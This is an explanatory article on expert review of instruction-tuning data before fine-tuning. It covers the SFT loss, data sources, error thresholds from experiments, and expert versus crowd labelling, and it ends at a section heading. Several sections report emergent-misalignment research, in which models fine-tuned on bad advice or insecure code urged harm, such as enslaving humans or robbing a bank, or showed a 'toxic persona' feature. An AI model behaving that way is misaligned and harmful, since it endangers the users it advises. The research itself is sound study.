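# Expert Review of Instruction-Tuning Data Before Fine-Tuning

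## What instruction-tuning data is and what expert reviewers do with it

Instruction tuning is a stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about Germany. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the responses it should give, and it starts to answer "Paris".

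Many of these examples concern medicine, law, engineering or another subject in which an ordinary reader cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Some developers therefore ask physicians, lawyers, engineers or professional linguists to review the examples before training, correct the bad ones and discard any that can't be fixed. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, observes that in most recent work people judge the finished model's answers rather than its training data. Much of the evidence for expert review is therefore indirect, and how much it helps is not fully settled.

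### One example, and how a model learns from it

An instruction pair is a request and its response. The tutorial's sample data includes the question "Is metoprolol a beta-blocker or antiplatelet drug?", with the response "Beta-blocker". Another pair asks for the drug classes of carvedilol and rivaroxaban, and its answer for rivaroxaban is "antithrombic" instead of the usual "antithrombotic". A proofreader would catch that, but a pharmacist would need to judge whether "anticoagulant" would be more exact.

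Training on such pairs goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. (Nazar and colleagues use that term for something else, further pretraining on medical text, so the two senses are easy to confuse.) The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Write *x* for the instruction and *y* for a response of *T* tokens. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

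$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*θ* is the model's adjustable weights, and the terms after the bar are the instruction and the response tokens before *t*. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction. The RLHF Book describes it as the pretraining loss, except that the developer masks the instruction tokens so that the model learns to write responses rather than instructions.

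The formula does not measure whether a response is true. Suppose each answer is a single token and a model already gives the correct answer, "beta-blocker", a probability of 0.95 and "antiplatelet" 0.05. The correct pair then has a loss of about 0.05, and training on it changes the model very little. If a careless writer had entered "antiplatelet" as the response instead, the loss would be about 3.0, and training would push up the target answer's score 19 times as strongly as with the correct pair. A wrong pair therefore has the strongest effect where the model already favored the right answer. One such pair does not undo what the model learned in pretraining, and other pairs may counteract it. Only experiments can show how many wrong pairs it takes to do real damage.

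The loss also weights every token equally. In a 300-token answer about a drug, the wrong dose may take up only one or two tokens, each weighted the same as a comma, so the reviewer has to recognize that the dose matters more. In conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the last reply and others on every assistant reply. In the second case, a reviewer who reads only the final answer misses part of what the model will learn. Reviewers also need to check the request, even though the model does not learn to write it, because a good answer paired with a garbled question teaches the model to answer something nobody asked.

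The RLHF Book adds, as a rule of thumb, that a model that goes through several further stages of training can recover from some noise in its instruction data, but it doesn't specify how much. Not every model goes through further stages. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, described a model that had neither reinforcement learning nor preference training after SFT.

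### Where the pairs come from

At first, people wrote instruction-tuning examples. Training for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT's release, No Robots, a human-written set of about 10,000 examples, was still among the best available.

Other datasets reuse material that professionals had already produced. MedQA and MedMCQA draw on medical examinations, and others use doctor-patient conversations and clinical notes with the names and addresses removed. Nazar and colleagues also describe a set of 400,000 pairs that researchers built from a public database of hospital records. GPT-3.5 paraphrased a little over 100 templates to produce 350,000 of the pairs, and the other 50,000 came from discharge summaries. A mistake in one template would appear in about 3,000 pairs, but a reviewer would need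 to find it only once.

Language models later took over the writing of instruction pairs. In 2023, the Alpaca project used GPT-3.5 to make 52,000 pairs with Self-Instruct, a method in which a model generates new pairs (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *CoachLM*). Data written wholly or partly by a model is called synthetic data. For a medical successor, MedInstruct-52k, GPT-4 expanded 167 expert-curated examples into over 52,000 pairs, or about 310 for each expert example.

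Alpaca is now outdated, though beginners still train on it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the same online textbook, puts it at around 10 million tokens of training text, against about 500 million for the later dataset Tülu 3 and about 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for training models to reason. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250 working years to read OpenThoughts 3 once. Lambert concludes that synthetic generation has "largely won" for instruction data because strong models now write better responses than most people can at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. ServiceNow's recipe is typical. An open model wrote the responses, including reasoning steps, for millions of pairs. ServiceNow then used an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade text) and, where possible,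 ran the code to find wrong responses for removal.

### Four jobs for an expert

An expert can write instruction pairs, correct existing ones, reject them, or audit a dataset by reading a sample. Expert review covers correcting, rejecting and auditing. Writing pairs is a separate job with its own difficulties, although a reviewer who replaces an entire response is in effect doing it. A small group of clinicians wrote pairs for Google's medical model Med-PaLM.

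Reviewers who correct a pair usually keep the request and fix the response, but sometimes they do the opposite. Correction takes the most time per pair. Liu and colleagues at Huawei had professional linguists correct part of the Alpaca data. Rejecting pairs is quicker, but it changes the mix of examples in the dataset. Liu and colleagues cite AlpaGasus, which used ChatGPT to choose about 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. The filter removed a large share of the programming examples, and the resulting model was comparatively weak at programming. Human reviewers could easily skew a dataset in the same way, for instance by discarding every pair about a rare disease because those take longest to check.

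In an audit, the expert reads a sample of the data and marks the errors, which gives the developer an estimated error rate for the whole dataset. This estimate is enough to decide whether the data is fit to train on or needs correction. The audit leaves nearly all of the data unchanged. With datasets of the size Lambert describes, it is the only one of the four jobs that lets human experts draw conclusions about the entire dataset.

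### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert has trained or worked professionally in the subject of the examples. A trained annotator has learned a project's guidelines and practised on sample items, but does not need to know the subject. A crowd worker signs up through an open platform, is paid per task or per hour, and needs no subject qualification.

Under these definitions, a person is an expert only in relation to a particular subject. A cardiologist, for example, has no special authority on contract law or punctuation. The Huawei reviewers were translators, editors and technical writers with an average of more than 11 years' experience, and they were clearly experts on grammar, tone and clarity. Liu and colleagues also credit them with a solid foundation in arithmetic, coding, science and general knowledge, but do not mention medical training. A linguist reviewing a pair about metoprolol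 is a well-educated lay reader. Much the same is true of the reporters in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, whom AI companies hire for their editorial judgement.

How a person was recruited is a poor guide to whether they are a domain expert. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, resembles a crowd platform in that it takes applications online and has an AI system conduct the interviews. But Fortune (2026) reports that the interview depends on the applicant's area of expertise and that Mercor's staff then review it. A lawyer working through Mercor is a domain expert when checking legal drafts but not when checking organic chemistry.

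### Preference rankings and grading criteria

Experts also produce two other kinds of training data, and the standard they apply differs for each.

For a preference ranking, the annotator sees two or more responses to one request and indicates which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The developer usually trains a second model on these choices to predict what people prefer. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct. Every response may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the comparison. So a physician can correctly rank the less dangerous of two bad answers first, but would be wrong to approve that answer as an instruction pair.

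Rankings also go out of date faster than instruction pairs. They work best when the ranked responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so each new model needs new rankings. An instruction pair that an expert has corrected can be reused to train the next model, at least until the medical guidelines change.

Grading criteria, or rubrics, are part of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can grade much of mathematics and programming by checking the answer or running the code. It can't grade an explanation of heart failure that way, so the grader uses a rubric instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that a rubric be based on expert guidance, ideally from human experts, and give more weight to facts than to style. Each item should also be clear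 enough for a grader to apply without knowing the subject. For a question about metoprolol, "identifies it as a beta-blocker" might be worth five points and "warns against stopping it suddenly" two, so a response that does only the first would score five out of seven.

Once a physician has written those two lines, a language model can use them to grade thousands of attempts. This makes criteria appealing but also risky, because a model applying a wrong criterion misgrades every attempt at that question, while a wrong instruction pair is only one bad example among many.

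### Where expert work goes now

AI companies do not publish how they divide experts' hours among the three kinds of data, so any estimate has to rely on interviews, job descriptions and what data vendors sell. Most of this evidence suggests that experts spend more time designing tasks and rubrics than writing SFT responses. Lambert says that, outside preference data, people now work mainly on writing prompts and on problems at the limit of what models can do. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build reinforcement-learning tasks. The tasks were used mainly for reinforcement learning, and Mercor, Surge and other vendors that once sold mainly human-labelled data now sell them too. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Fortune describes them grading financial memos and legal briefs against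 detailed rubrics. Some contractors also write the rubrics, work that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing a bar exam.

Synthetic data has replaced human preference data less than it has replaced hand-written SFT responses. Academic studies find that synthetic preferences do about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

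Experts may not keep writing the rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that trained models of widely different sizes on expert-written rubrics, with gains that carried over to new tests. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several language models, rather than experts, propose the criteria, and a further step merges them into one checklist. Synthetic data displaced human writers of SFT responses in much the same way, and I see no strong reason why rubrics would be different.

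Labs still use SFT. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as the first stage after pretraining, now with full reasoning traces as the responses. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw it growing for examples in which a model alternates between thinking and using software tools. Another said that labs behind the frontier tend to want SFT data more than reinforcement learning, which is hard to run at scale. Some SFT data consists of "gold trajectories", complete records of a task that a person has verified as successful. These are longer and more tedious for an expert to check than a one-word answer about metoprolol, because a trajectory can reach a sound conclusion after forty steps, several of them wrong, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all forty.

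## Deciding how much checking a dataset needs

How much review is worth doing depends on how the errors would affect the model if left in. This effect varies greatly with the kind of data. In one experiment, a model got better at mathematics after training only on solutions with wrong final answers. In another, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In most such experiments, researchers take training examples of known quality, corrupt some of them, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with a model trained on clean examples.

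### Wrong advice affects more than its own subject

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on responses that contained code with security holes but did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then produced statements that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on wrong or harmful examples in one narrow subject.

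*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance, mathematics and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote three answers to each question, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and fewer visible faults. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted responses that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

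All of the sets of wrong answers, and none of the correct ones, produced misalignment. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd responses, which the grader classed as incoherent. The result is still a good argument for paying domain experts, because a careful lay reader would reject the advice never to see a doctor but would probably miss the subtle errors.

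Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad pairs in a 6,000-pair dataset to find out how many it takes to cause misalignment. Subtly wrong health advice was enough at 25% (1,500 pairs), while insecure code took 75% and had a mild effect. A proportion below 25% is not necessarily safe, because the effect may begin somewhat lower, and the researchers cite earlier work in which much smaller fractions of planted data changed a model's behaviour.

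They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks that activity down into features, many of which a person can recognise. One of the 2.1 million features responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the pairs (300 of 6,000) were bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment at that level.

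Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice can lower the loss by making that character more prominent, along with its other habits. If this is right, a wrong health answer teaches the model both about health and about what sort of speaker to be.

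The 5% result suggests that a developer who tests only the finished model could miss an early effect of bad data. But it is weaker evidence than the 25% result. The study did not show that a model with a raised feature and no bad behaviour later causes harm, so the 5% result is best taken as a reason for caution.

Repairing the damage also took little data. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. The misalignment almost disappeared. (They report this as 120 examples, although 35 times four is 140 and their summary table gives 200.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of responses misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more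 likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with correct code.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. A developer who can afford expert review of only 500 pairs may want to train on those last. Those pairs would probably restore the model's general manner, but they would not correct a wrong dose it had learned from the other 5,500.

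### Deliberate errors and honest ones

All of that bad advice was deliberately wrong. Most errors in a real dataset come from slips, gaps in knowledge or careless work, and they may not have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues trained models on flawed data written by humans, including vulnerable functions from real software projects, about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions, and the defective part of a broader question-and-answer collection. For comparison, they also used good data of the same kinds. Some models became misaligned within five to ten training steps, including models trained only on benign data. One model trained on harmless Python functions suggested that a user deal with a trespassing neighbour by urinating on the lawn every morning.

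The details of these results give little reason to think that human-written data is dangerous. The misalignment rose and fell with incoherence, and when the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of responses were misaligned. Bad data scored only slightly and inconsistently worse than good data, and the toxic persona feature hardly changed. The researchers conclude that this is probably a different effect, which they think comes from training a model on text unlike its own. When GPT-4o minimally reworded four of the datasets, both the incoherence and the misalignment fell.

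Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on instruction pairs that a language model had derived from the same content did. They add that every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment was written by a language model.

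This is only partly reassuring, because language models now write most instruction data. None of these experiments covers what is probably the most common case, synthetic advice that was meant to be correct but sometimes isn't. The OpenAI thresholds come from deliberately bad advice, so they may well overstate the danger of accidental mistakes. But a developer who buys data from an unknown source can't be sure that its mistakes are accidental.

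### Smaller models and shorter training

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples each. All the examples were subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. After this training, 17% to 35% of the models' responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers.

With insecure code the effect is much less common. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The choice of subject probably explains much of the gap, since GPT-4o also needed three times as large a share of bad code as of bad health advice to show the effect. The tests also differed. Vetter and colleagues used eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing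 that the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance had given a misalignment rate of 6%, compared with 20% on the eight. The range of 17% to 35% is therefore likely to be somewhat high.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. In a medical version of the experiment, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases.

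Stopping training early is easy, and a developer should probably do it, but it doesn't replace review. The task in the main experiment was writing insecure code, so a model that kept 90% of its task performance had still learned 90% of the harmful behavior, even though it hadn't extended that behavior to other subjects. A model trained on flawed medical data and stopped early might likewise be polite and still recommend the wrong drug.

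### A disputed threshold of 10% to 25%

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, asked what share of wrong data a developer can tolerate. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. The rest were obviously or subtly wrong, except in coding, where they used only obvious errors. An LLM judge graded each model on 100 machine-written questions in its subject.

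Their accounts of the result conflict. In the abstract they write that 10–25% incorrect data will "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results section they write that the same amount has "insignificant effects" on both performance and moral alignment. In the conclusion they call the tolerable level of error "shockingly low", which agrees with the abstract. Their description of the graphs supports the results section. Performance in finance, health and law rises steeply as the correct share goes from 10% to 25% and then levels off, and misalignment becomes noticeable only when more than 75% of the data is wrong. They may have confused 10–25% correct with 10–25% incorrect.

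The study has other problems. The point marked "100% correct" on the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the gap between it and the models trained on 90% correct data combines the effect of the errors with the effect of fine-tuning itself. The untuned model already answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly, so the experiment could show almost no benefit from good data and little except harm. The account of the labels is also inconsistent. According to the methods section, three experts sorted the examples with very high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but according to the limitations, the correctness labels came from OpenAI.

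Two of the three authors, including the first, work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data to AI developers and so gains if developers worry about data quality. But they also advise developers to consider not fine-tuning at all, which would earn such a company nothing.

One finding that holds across their descriptions is that a model trained on mostly wrong data does badly, and that most of the loss disappears once at least half the data is correct. On health advice, they disagree with Wang and colleagues, who saw misalignment at 25% wrong data with the same model and number of examples. Wang and colleagues documented their tests more fully and read samples of the responses the grader flagged. Until someone repeats the experiment, 25% is the more prudent figure to plan with.

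### Reasoning traces tolerate wrong answers

A reasoning trace is the long working-out a model writes before its final answer, including false starts, checks and corrections. Developers train new models on traces from stronger models, and usually keep only the traces that end in the right answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether this filter matters. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces and trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them. They then trained it afresh on damaged versions, and on about the same number of traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests. (The published table gives 56.7 for the untuned model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

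| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before tuning) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Only traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, correct written solution kept | 49.5 |

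Li and colleagues stress that the model trained on wrong-answer traces scored only 3.2 points lower than the one trained on correct traces. But correct traces raised the score by just 12.1 points, so training on wrong answers lost about a quarter of that gain. However, about three quarters of the difference between the two models comes from AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, where the model trained on wrong answers solved nine and the other solved twelve, a gap that could easily be luck.

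The bottom two rows are more striking. Shuffling the steps removed about 10 of the 12 points gained, even though every example still ended with a correct solution and explanation. Deleting the steps left the model worse than before training. Reviewers who tidy a trace by cutting its dead ends and reversals would therefore probably do more harm than if they left a few arithmetic errors in place.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written traces with solutions written by people. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, scored 17% on a set of competition problems after training on correct human solutions, 19% after training on a larger model's traces with wrong answers, and 23% after training on the larger model's traces with correct answers. On grade-school problems, training on the wrong-answer traces gave slightly better results than training on the correct-answer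 ones. These are the highest scores from each training run, so they all overstate performance, and the gap between 17% and 19% is only ten problems.

Chandra and colleagues think a model can learn more from a wrong solution than a correct one because it learns more easily from text that resembles its own. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the small model's score rose from 17% to 20%, and a nine-billion-parameter model gained seven points. This agrees with what OpenAI's researchers saw when GPT-4o reworded human data. These results also suggest that experts should change as little as possible when correcting a synthetic response, although neither group tested expert corrections.

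The other reason is that a wrong answer often follows from mostly sound work. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from the larger model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four had fundamental flaws. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from a list. It reached the right total, nine, by a muddled method that included duplicates, so a program that compares final answers would have approved the trace.

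The tolerance has limits. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, the same small model scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the correct ones. With a quarter of the traces flawed, the score on the competition problems fell from 23% to 18%. With half flawed it was 14%, and with only flawed traces it was 8%, below the model's 12% without training. They call the 25% result tolerance because it still matches the result from human-written solutions, but the model lost nearly half of the improvement it had gained from training on only correct traces.

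More recently, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 39,000 correct attempts at mathematics problems, then repeated the training with about 98,000 incorrect attempts added. The larger set further improved the model's reasoning outside mathematics, enough to match a model trained by reinforcement learning. They suspect that the failed attempts still contained useful steps. Because the study compared adding wrong attempts with adding nothing, it does not show that a wrong attempt is as useful as a right one.

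Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained a model on wrong attempts at logic puzzles before reinforcement learning. On some of the eight puzzles, the model did better than with reinforcement learning alone. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that later training stages can make up for some noise in the instruction data.

### Why both sets of results can hold

A reasoning trace mainly teaches the model how to break up a problem, try an approach, check it, and backtrack. The tests then use new problems, so the particular numbers in the training examples never come up again and it hardly matters whether they were right. A factual answer or a piece of advice teaches content the model is supposed to repeat, and a way of dealing with people. If a training example gives the wrong drug dose, the model may give a user the same wrong dose.

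The loss formula weights every token equally, which is another reason to check short answers more carefully than long traces. In a trace of 3,000 tokens, a wrong final answer may take up five, and the other 2,995 may be decent work. When the whole response is "antiplatelet" and the correct answer was "beta-blocker", the model has only the error to learn from.

This doesn't explain why deliberately wrong answers in mathematics, one of the eight subjects in the OpenAI experiments, misaligned GPT-4o much as wrong health advice did. Intent may explain the difference. The wrong traces that helped came from models' attempts to solve the problem. GPT-4o was instructed to write wrong answers, and text written that way may well suggest a deceitful or mocking author whatever the subject. The flawed traces with invented formulas were also deliberately wrong, and they did harm where failed attempts had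 helped.

The studies also measured different things. Those on traces reported scores on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, but not whether their models had become unpleasant. A model could in principle pass one kind of test and fail the other. So the distinction between procedure and content is a reasonable reading of the separate studies, but no single experiment has tested it.

None of these experiments used medical reasoning traces, where expert review matters most. A medical trace teaches a procedure (weighing symptoms, ruling out causes) and ends in advice that somebody may follow. Until someone tests these traces, it seems wise to hold the conclusion to the standard for advice and to tolerate a mistaken step in the reasoning only if the trace later corrects it.

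### True facts that are new to the model

Even accurate pairs can harm a model if they contain facts it did not learn in pretraining. Fine-tuning on these facts can make the model hallucinate (fluently state false things) about subjects it used to know.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this with short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. For each question they tried ten different prompts, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. All the answers in the training data were correct.

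The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at other questions. A simple equation described the result well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 39.8% if training stops when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. It gives 36.4% if training continues until the model has learned them all.

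The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. Its accuracy was 56% on questions that the original model had always answered correctly, compared with 96% for a copy whose training ended early.

Gekhman and colleagues found that either removing the unknown facts or stopping training early prevented most of the harm. They also found a reason not to filter too strictly, since training only on facts the model knew perfectly gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it knew less reliably gave 43.6%.

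Most of these early studies relied on questions that a model answers from memory and mixed several types of knowledge together, a limitation that prompted *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment on newer open models and on real instruction data. When they trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak, but it stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. On 15,000 pairs from Alpaca, where facts are only part of the content, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but only 2.6 points from where the model had started. The effect therefore seems real but modest for ordinary instruction data.

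They also offer a partial fix called self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the 15-point fall to about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The cause appears to be interference between similar names. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that the invented city of "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. Drug names resemble each other by design (metoprolol, atenolol, propranolol), so facts about new drugs might be especially damaging, though this experiment did not include any.

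When a pharmacist reviewing a dataset adds a correct but obscure drug interaction to a response, the pair becomes more accurate but possibly worse as training data. The pharmacist can't tell by reading which facts the model has already learned, so a computer has to test for that.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) built such a test. They split each response in a crowd-written dataset of 3,468 pairs into separate claims and asked the untuned model five questions about each claim, twice each. If too few of the answers supported the claim, or too many contradicted it, another language model rewrote the response without that claim. About a fifth of the factual claims failed the test.

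After training on the trimmed responses, the model wrote biographies in which Wikipedia supported 56% of the claims, up from 36% with the original data. But it refused to write about 252 of the 500 people, up from four, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the model trained on the original data made things up. Trimming the responses made the model more cautious without adding to its knowledge. That could be acceptable for a medical assistant, but it would do little for a developer who wants to add information about a new drug. Becker and colleagues think further pretraining, or letting the model look things up, suits that purpose better than SFT.

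### Matching the checking to the data

Before setting a budget, a developer needs to know roughly what the error rate is, which an audit can show, and what the model is meant to learn from each pair. The table is based on the experiments and some judgement. None of the researchers measured the benefit of an extra hour of expert review, and most of them used models that developers have since replaced, so the recommended levels are starting points. The last two rows are based on inference alone.

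| Type of data | What errors did in experiments | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on health, law or money | 25% subtly wrong health advice misaligned GPT-4o, and an internal warning sign appeared at 5% bad data | Highest. A domain expert reads every pair if the dataset is small enough. Otherwise, experts audit a sample and the developer corrects or rejects pairs until errors are well below 5%. |
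| Short factual answers | A wrong answer is all the model has to learn from. True but unfamiliar facts made models less accurate on facts they already knew. | High. An expert checks accuracy, a program tests whether the model already knows the fact, and the developer stops training early. |
| Computer code | Misalignment appeared only at 75% insecure code, but the model still learned to write insecure code | Medium. Programs test all of it, and an engineer reviews whatever touches security. |
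| Reasoning traces in mathematics and puzzles | Wrong final answers cost little on most tests but a lot on Countdown. Shuffled steps removed most of the gain. | Low. A program checks the answers, and an expert reads a sample to see whether the steps follow from one another. |
| Reasoning traces that end in professional advice | Not tested | High. An expert checks the conclusion as advice and looks for mistakes that the trace never corrects. |
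| Summaries and rewrites of a text supplied in the request | Not tested | Low to medium. A language professional reads a sample, with a domain expert for technical texts. |

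## Choosing between experts and crowd workers

Domain experts are scarce and expensive, so a developer might instead have several crowd workers review each instruction pair and vote. A direct test would give the same pairs to experts and to a crowd, train the same model on each corrected set, and compare the results, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiments compare expert and non-expert labels on other kinds of text, using models that are tiny by current standards.

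This may be partly because researchers think they already know the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, compares language models with human experts on specialist datasets but leaves out crowd workers, on the grounds that they might not be able to do the work well enough.

### Training the same model on expert and crowd labels

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test, using medical data. Crowd workers had already annotated 4,741 clinical trial abstracts, with the task of highlighting every phrase that described a treatment. The researchers hired five people with advanced medical training to re-annotate 1,000 abstracts chosen at random and 1,000 that a program predicted crowd workers would find difficult. About 250 abstracts were in both groups.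 The researchers then trained the same model on different versions of the labels.

In the table below, precision is the share of the model's highlighted phrases that were correct, recall is the share of all correct phrases that the model highlighted, and F1 combines the two.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random abstracts, crowd labels | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
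| 1,000 random abstracts, expert labels | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| 1,000 difficult abstracts, crowd labels | 83.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 difficult abstracts, expert labels | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| All abstracts, crowd labels | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| All abstracts, expert labels for the 1,000 difficult ones | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |

A thousand abstracts with expert labels were more useful than nearly five thousand with crowd labels. Crowd workers seldom highlighted a wrong phrase but had low recall, often missing a right one, which Yang and colleagues attributed to a lack of medical knowledge. If crowd workers behave the same way when they review instruction pairs, they will reject few good pairs and approve many bad ones. They may behave differently, though, because highlighting phrases and judging an answer are different tasks.

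The experts also agreed with each other more. When two experts marked treatments in the same text, their markings had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.43 for two crowd workers.

The expert labels cost $3,000, or about $1.50 per abstract, and were most cost-effective on difficult text. Having experts label the 600 hardest abstracts brought the F1 score to 68.1%, about the same as having them label 1,000 random ones. The hard sentences tended to have complicated grammar and a lot of jargon. Contracts and court opinions have both, so the pattern may well extend to law, but this experiment covered only medicine.

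The researchers also raised the score from 65.3% to 68.8%, at much lower cost, by keeping all the crowd labels but giving the hardest sentences less weight in training. This gain was about two thirds of the gain from having experts label the difficult abstracts, and it required no new expert labels for training. A developer who compares expert review only with doing nothing will therefore overstate what the experts add. This method suits instruction data less well, though, because giving every difficult pair less weight would leave the model with less practice on the questions where it probably needs the most.

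The expert advantage may also be somewhat inflated. Medical experts labelled the test set too, so a model trained on expert labels gains partly from learning the experts' conventions. An earlier study of medical text by Dumitrache and colleagues (2018) found no clear advantage for experts. Yang and colleagues suggest the results differ because their own task was harder and the earlier experts were only medical students. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

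### When the expert is a careful amateur

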